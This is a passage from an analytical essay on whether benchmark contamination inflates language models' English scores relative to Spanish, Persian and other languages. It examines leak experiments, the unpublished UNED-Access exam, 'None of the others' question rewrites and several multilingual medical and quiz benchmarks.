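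Wei, Li and colleagues tested a version of this method on the Hubble models, where the true answer is known. It typically labelled about 60% of the items as leaked when the real share was 30%. On PIQA with one copy of each leaked item, the uncorrected score was off by 0.9 points and the corrected one by 9.5. (They replaced the original word-overlap measure with one based on token probabilities, so the original may be more accurate.) A published estimate of several points could therefore be mostly an artefact of the method.

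They propose that developers deliberately add some test items to the training data, in known numbers, and use them to calibrate the correction. With 16 copies of each leaked item, their best method reduced the error on MMLU from 6.4 points to 1.4. With one copy, it was slightly worse than no correction, but this matters little because one copy inflates scores so little.

#### The MultiSynt/MT comparison

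Idahl and colleagues trained two models on their untranslated English source text, one with the documents that overlapped with benchmarks and one without them. They found no consistent difference in scores.

This is weak evidence that leaks are harmless. Both models had only 0.6 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens of the English source text, not the translations. That is about eight times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for their size, enough for a small model to forget a small leak. The filter flagged 34,969 of about 155 million documents, or 0.02%, and ignored any matching phrase that occurred ten or more times, so it may have left in the most widely copied questions.

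The five benchmarks they scored were also a poor choice for finding an effect. They left out BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that accounted for two-thirds of the flagged documents, as well as MMLU. Among the tests they used, HellaSwag had 3,034 flagged documents, the two parts of the ARC science test had 266 between them, PIQA had two and OpenBookQA had one. Removing one or two documents could hardly change a score, so the comparison could not have found inflation on PIQA or OpenBookQA. It also does not show whether leaks raise MMLU scores, or whether translated leaks raise scores in other languages.

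### When English scores could rise by several points

The next table gives a rough estimate, based on the Hubble results, of English score inflation on MMLU-style questions. The estimate assumes that 27.7% of the items leaked, the rate in the open corpus DCLM-baseline, and that r depends only on the number of copies.

| Clean English score | 1 copy (r = 0.13) | 16 copies (r = 0.46) | 64 or more copies (r = 0.95) |
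|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 1.7 points | 5.9 points | 12.1 points |
| 70% | 1.1 points | 3.8 points | 7.9 points |
| 90% | 0.4 points | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |

A weaker model could easily gain several points from repeated leaks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the earlier estimate of 2.7 points assumed that every leak corrected a missed answer, which the Hubble results suggest would take 64 copies or more. With one copy of each leaked item, inflation would explain only a small part of even the 1.9-point average lead of the model's English score over its scores in the high-resource languages. With 16 copies, it could explain most of that lead if none of the benefit carried over to those languages, but less than a tenth of English's 16-point lead over Igbo.

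Sixteen copies in Hubble's 500 billion tokens is a high rate. The *K2-Horizon* team found about eight matches per MMLU question in what must have been more than 20 trillion tokens. At that rate, 500 billion tokens would contain less than a fifth of a copy of the average question. If only relative frequency mattered, ordinary web leaks would have almost no effect on a model trained on more than 20 trillion tokens.

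The effect may not always be so small. Larger models memorise text from fewer copies, and nobody has published a controlled experiment of this kind on a model close to the size of the leading ones. Some questions are also copied far more often than average, and a few hundred of these could raise a score by a point or more.

Leaks late in training are probably the greater risk. Questions that leak through instruction-tuning sets come with their answers, and little training remains in which the model could forget them. OLMo-7B gained 17 points immediately after training on only four copies of each question. If just 27.7% of the questions had leaked, the same effect would have raised its scores by nearly 5 points. But further training does not always preserve or strengthen the effect of a leak. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, fine-tuning on other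 examples raised the scores of lightly contaminated models and lowered those of heavily contaminated ones.

Late leaks don't necessarily favour English either. The *Apertus 1.5* team estimated that one instruction-tuning collection contained thousands of translated benchmark items, and such items would raise scores in other languages under the same favourable conditions. The Hubble models were trained only on English, and Kocyigit and colleagues tested only translation, so neither experiment measured how much an English leak of factual questions raises scores in another language after ordinary pretraining.

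## Whether the English lead survives on unpublished questions

If leaked questions cause the English lead, the lead should shrink on a test that no model has seen. Researchers can check this without access to the training data, so the method also works on closed models. But very few question sets exist in at least two languages and have stayed off the web, as the method requires. The most useful set so far comes from a Spanish university.

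### A Spanish entrance exam

*Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues, 2024) introduces UNED-Access 2024, a private dataset of 1,003 multiple-choice questions. The questions come from the 2009 to 2022 exams of an access course that UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, runs for people over 25 who want to start a degree. They cover 11 subjects, including biology, economics, psychology, literature and mathematics. Professional translators produced the English versions by hand.

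The test is not perfectly secret. UNED does not normally release the answers, but candidates have been sitting these exams for years. The researchers searched the web and occasionally found PDFs of the exams with the right answers marked in pen, usually from coaching academies. Any such copies in a model's training data would be in Spanish, so a small leak would lower the English lead.

Some subjects have three answer options and others four, so the paper uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

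kappa = (accuracy − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M)

M is the number of options. A model that guesses scores 0, a perfect model scores 1, and 70% accuracy on four-option questions gives a kappa of 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. The language gap is the English kappa minus the Spanish kappa, as a percentage of the Spanish kappa. The table shows seven of the 12 models.

| Model | English | Spanish | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
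| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.81 | −2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.77 | +0.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.67 | −3.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.55 | +9.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.43 | +5.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.25 | +26.0% |
| Leniachat-Gemma-2B | 0.15 | 0.11 | +37.3% |

The gap is negligible for the best models, and five of the 12 did slightly better in Spanish. The smallest model's 37% gap is a difference of only 0.04 between two very low scores, or about 3 points of accuracy. Dividing the difference by the Spanish score makes it look larger in a weak model. This probably explains some of the strong negative correlation (−0.87) the researchers found between a model's English score and its language gap.

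Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that awkward translations and a little Spanish contamination may outweigh the best models' greater skill in English. They do not conclude that these models know Spanish better than English.

They also ran the 12 models on 2,822 English MMLU questions from similar subjects. Scores on the two English tests had a correlation of 0.98, which they take as a sign that contamination affects all models about equally. That may be true, but the correlation has little bearing on the English lead, because both sets of scores are in English and so cannot show whether leaks helped English more than Spanish. The correlation is also a poor test for leaks. If leaks added five points to every model's MMLU score, it would not change. Uneven leaks of a few points would hardly lower it, because the models' scores range much more widely, from near guessing to almost 0.8.

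### The same models on MMLU

*None of the Others*, a 2025 paper by some of the same researchers, provides the missing comparison. Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested a newer set of models on UNED-Access and on 13,346 MMLU questions, each in English and Spanish. The Spanish MMLU was OpenAI's professional translation, so human translators worked on both tests.

The paper does not report an average English lead, so the leads below were calculated here from its 16 rows of accuracies, which are rounded to whole percentages.

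| Model | MMLU, English / Spanish | English lead | UNED-Access, English / Spanish | English lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% / 86% | +3 | 92% / 93% | −1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 85% | +1 | 87% / 89% | −2 |
| GPT-4o | 84% / 82% | +2 | 85% / 84% | +1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% / 73% | +5 | 75% / 77% | −2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% / 72% | 0 | 60% / 77% | −17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% / 60% | +6 | 72% / 68% | +4 |
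| Llama 3 8B | 64% / 56% | +8 | 66% / 65% | +1 |
| Average of all 16 models | – | +3.8 | – | −0.4 |
| Average without DeepSeek-R1-70B | – | +4.0 | – | +0.7 |

DeepSeek-R1-70B is an obvious outlier. No other model's scores on UNED-Access differ by more than 4 points between languages, and it is hard to believe that a model with 77% in Spanish would do worse in English than Llama 3 8B. A fault in the English run, such as a program misreading the model's answers, seems more likely. Leaving the model out raises the UNED-Access figure from slightly below zero to slightly above.

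With or without that model, the English lead is three to four points smaller on the unpublished test. Of the 16 models, 14 had a smaller lead on UNED-Access than on MMLU. The exceptions were Llama 2 7B and Leniachat, two of the weakest.

### Secrecy and source language

The difference in results between MMLU and UNED-Access is consistent with leaks inflating English scores, but translation errors could also contribute to it. MMLU is a public test written in English and UNED-Access is a private one written in Spanish, so translation errors lower Spanish scores on MMLU and English scores on UNED-Access.

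The content also favours the source language. MMLU includes questions on American law and history, while 94 of the UNED-Access questions, nearly a tenth, are about the Spanish language. One asks which of four sentences uses accents correctly, and those sentences stay in Spanish in the English version.

Separating the two explanations would take four kinds of test, and this comparison has only two of them.

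| | Written in English | Written in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | MMLU: +4.0 | Missing |
| **Unpublished** | Missing | UNED-Access: +0.7 |

The three views of the English lead predict different results for the missing cells. Suppose first that leaks inflate scores only in the source language, and that the two tests don't otherwise differ. The true lead is then the 0.7 points on UNED-Access, and leaks added the other 3.3 on MMLU. English should also lead by 0.7 points on an unpublished English test. On a public Spanish test, leaks should help Spanish instead, and if they helped it by 3.3 points, English would trail by 2.6.

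If the lead instead comes from translation errors and the knowledge that models have picked up in each language, publishing a test should not affect it. The unpublished English test should then have the same lead as MMLU, 4.0, and the public Spanish test should have the same lead as UNED-Access, 0.7.

The view that leaks raise scores in every language predicts roughly the same English lead as this one, because a leak that helps both languages hardly changes the lead. Unlike this one, it also predicts lower scores in both languages on unpublished tests. Models scored a little higher on UNED-Access than on MMLU, but the UNED-Access exams may be easier.

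| Missing test | Leaks inflate only the source language | Leaks raise scores in all languages | The lead has other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished, written in English | +0.7 | About +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Public, written in Spanish | −2.6 | About +0.7 | +0.7 |

These are extreme cases, and the real explanation could be a mixture. Spanish questions may also leak less than English ones, which would bring the −2.6 closer to zero. The table still shows which results would count for or against leaks.

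### "None of the others"

Sánchez Salido and colleagues tried to detect memorisation more directly by changing the questions. They replaced each right answer with "None of the other answers", which then became the right answer. The invented Australian question would become:

*In which city did Australia's federal parliament meet until 1927? (A) Sydney (B) None of the other answers (C) Canberra (D) Perth*

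A model that has memorised the link between this question and the word "Melbourne" can no longer find that word among the options. It has to reject Sydney, Canberra and Perth. (A model that has memorised only the letter B will still get the question right if the new option stays in the same place.)

Every model did worse on the changed questions. On the English MMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%, and o3-mini from 89% to 65%. The researchers argue that scores fall more on public tests and on questions in their original language, and that both patterns are signs of contamination. Their averages do not match the claim about original-language questions. The next table shows the relative drops they reported and the drops in percentage points, which are calculated from their results.

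| Test and language | Relative drop | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English (original) | 56.85% | 35.6 |
| MMLU, Spanish (translation) | 58.43% | 34.4 |
| UNED-Access, Spanish (original) | 49.78% | 31.4 |
| UNED-Access, English (translation) | 50.16% | 32.3 |

The relative drop is larger in translation on both tests. Only the drop in points on MMLU fits the claim, and that difference is just over a point. All of these differences are small, and without DeepSeek-R1-70B the two relative drops on MMLU are almost equal, at 59.5% and 59.7%.

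The difference between the public and the private test is larger, with a relative drop about 7 percentage points greater on MMLU than on UNED-Access. But about 45% of UNED-Access questions have only three options, while MMLU questions have four. Rejecting two wrong answers is easier than rejecting three, so one would expect a smaller drop on UNED-Access even if MMLU had never leaked.

The replacement also makes questions harder for a model that has never seen them. Suppose a model is sure of 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, scoring 70%. Exam writers often offer "none of the others" as a wrong answer, so the model may have learned to avoid it when guessing. If it never guesses that option, its score on the changed questions falls to 60%, a relative drop of 14%, without any contamination. A model that is sure of only 20% of the answers would fall from 40% to 20%, a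 relative drop of half. Weaker knowledge alone produces a larger relative drop, which could be why the drop on MMLU is slightly larger in Spanish.

Several models do avoid the option. Gemma 7B, for example, scored 7% on the changed English MMLU, far below chance. Models lost half their accuracy even on an unpublished exam, so most of the drop must come from something other than memorised test items.

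### Public exams written in other languages

More recent work partly fills one of the missing cells. HEAD-QA v2 has 12,751 questions from the exams that Spanish graduates take to specialise in medicine, nursing, pharmacy and other health professions. The Spanish Ministry of Health publishes the exams with their answers, so the Spanish versions could easily have entered training data. In *HEAD-QA v2*, Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) tested four open models on the Spanish originals and on an English machine translation. The UNED study used the same models or close relatives.

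| Model | MMLU | UNED-Access | HEAD-QA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | +4 | −1 | +4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | +8 | +2 | +6.8 |
| Llama 8B (3 or 3.1) | +8 | +1 | +8.5 |
| Llama 70B (3 or 3.1) | +5 | −2 | −0.1 |
| Average English lead | +6.3 | 0.0 | +4.9 |

For these four models, English leads by 5 points on HEAD-QA. If leaks inflated only the source language, English would trail by about 6 points. If the gap depended on source language alone, it would be zero, so something else must differ between the two Spanish exams. Medical knowledge may be better documented in English than the subjects of a general entrance exam are.

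The translation method probably matters too. Llama 3.1 8B translated HEAD-QA into English, and language models seem to do well on such translations. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) compares 25 models on the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. Average accuracy on Belebele, a reading test, was 98.8% in English, 94.1% in the human translations and 97.7% in the language models' translations. On XNLI, a sentence-comparison test, the figures were 91.2%, 81.2% and 87.1%.

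Machine translation thus accounted for 3.6 points on one test and 5.9 on the other. Subtracting these amounts from the HEAD-QA lead would leave between −1.0 and +1.3 points, close to the UNED-Access result. The correction is crude because it comes from reading tasks and from translation out of English, but the corrected figure is still far from −6.

Leaks in English could also have widened the English lead on HEAD-QA. An earlier version of the dataset, from 2019, included English translations of 6,765 questions from the 2013 to 2017 exams. If those translations had raised English scores much, models should do worse in English on the exams from 2018 onwards, but Correa-Guillén and colleagues found English accuracy stable from year to year.

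The newest models show almost no gap between English and Spanish on exams of this kind. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) used 172 rheumatology questions from the same Spanish medical exam. GPT-6 Sol got 171 right in each language. Two small models still did better in English, Gemma 4 12B by 1.7 points and Qwen3-8B by 4.1, though with so few questions these leads could be due to chance. A model that had memorised the published answer keys would also get nearly everything right, so GPT-6 Sol's score does not show that it is uncontaminated.

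Results on Persian exams are similar for the leading models of 2025. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams*, Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad (2026) tested four models on 433 engineering questions from the public exams of 2024 and 2025. One bilingual engineer translated the questions into English, and another checked the translations.

| Model | English | Persian | English lead |
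|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.6% | 79.2% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.5% | 78.3% | +0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 73.0% | 70.4% | +2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.1% | 71.4% | −0.2 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the results do not rule out a small effect of leaks in either direction. The researchers did not turn off web search, so the models may have used it while answering, and a search in Persian could have found the official answers. Many of the questions depend more on calculation or a circuit diagram than on remembered facts.

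Even with near-zero leads, the models also often got a question right in one language and wrong in the other. This happened on between 14% and 20% of the questions across the four models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, got 37 questions right only in English and 38 only in Persian. A test can therefore have no overall English lead even if a model often fails to use knowledge in one language that it can use in another.

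In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open-weight models on 3,300 questions from a free quiz website in six European languages. The questions seem to have been written in French first, since the researchers used thousands more from the site only in French. The models averaged 51% in both English and French, 47% in Italian, 46% in German and Spanish, and 45% in Dutch.

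If French is the source language, English and Spanish are both translations here, so an advantage for the source language cannot explain English's 5-point lead over Spanish. Part of the lead comes from models with little or no training in Spanish, but Llama 3 70B, which the researchers list as trained on both languages, also scored higher in English (63%) than in Spanish (58%). Leaks are a less likely cause than on MMLU, because the researchers found only 214 mentions of the website in FineWeb2, a 20-terabyte collection of web text, although copies of the questions elsewhere might not name the site.

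### Questions newer than the models

Questions written after a model's training has ended can take the place of secret ones. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared 960 new questions with two public English-source tests, MMMLU and TriviaQA. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the new questions, which cover the history, geography, culture and celebrities of six language areas, and the researchers checked them by hand. They put each question to ten open-weight models in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi.

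On MMMLU, accuracy was 19.8 points higher in English than in Hindi. On the new questions, the language of the question mattered less than which culture it was about and which language the model had to answer in. Leaks would produce this pattern if they had inflated the English MMMLU scores. But the new questions also covered different topics, required written answers instead of a choice of letter, and had better translations. Reviewers found major defects in 38 of the 144 MMMLU items they checked, and in 23 of those the options no longer matched the English ones. They found one such defect among 144 of the new items.

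The scoring method alone could have hidden most of the MMMLU gap. Yeom and colleagues first used another language model to grade the answers, which put the English lead over Hindi at only 3.8 points. That model marked many wrong answers as correct, so they switched to comparing the chosen letter with the answer key. The 16-point difference between the two methods is several times the difference between MMLU and UNED-Access.

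Two other recent benchmarks use questions that people wrote or collected in many languages and researchers then translated into English. In *CulturALL* (2026), which asks about everyday situations in different cultures, accuracy was 44.5% in the original languages and 36.4% in English. In *MSQA* (2026), which asks short factual questions, translation into English brought modest gains. *MSQA* reports direct evidence for the answer in English sources for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so the gains probably did not come from leaked English copies.

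Both tests were new and neither had English as its source language, yet English trailed by 8 points on one and was slightly ahead on the other. The choice of questions can thus move the lead by more than the 3 or 4 points that separate MMLU from UNED-Access, so the UNED-Access figure is not a reliable measure of the English lead without contamination.

Tests about recent events could avoid leaks altogether, but few measure an English lead. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) takes facts from after the models' training, teaches them to a model in one language, and tests the model in others. It therefore measures how well new knowledge transfers between languages, not how much more a model already knows in English.

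There are also still almost no unpublished tests written in English. The closest is the hidden half of MultiLoKo's translated English questions, but Hupkes and Bogoychev drew it from less-visited Wikipedia pages than the public half, so the two halves differ in difficulty as well as in whether they are published.

English questions are also especially hard to keep unpublished. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) notes that problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, appear in public collections within days of release. It reports finding the problems of a Turkish olympiad from May 2026 only in the organiser's PDF. A team that wanted to test the English lead on unpublished questions would probably have to commission the English questions itself, pay for translations as good as those of UNED-Access, and test every model before releasing anything.
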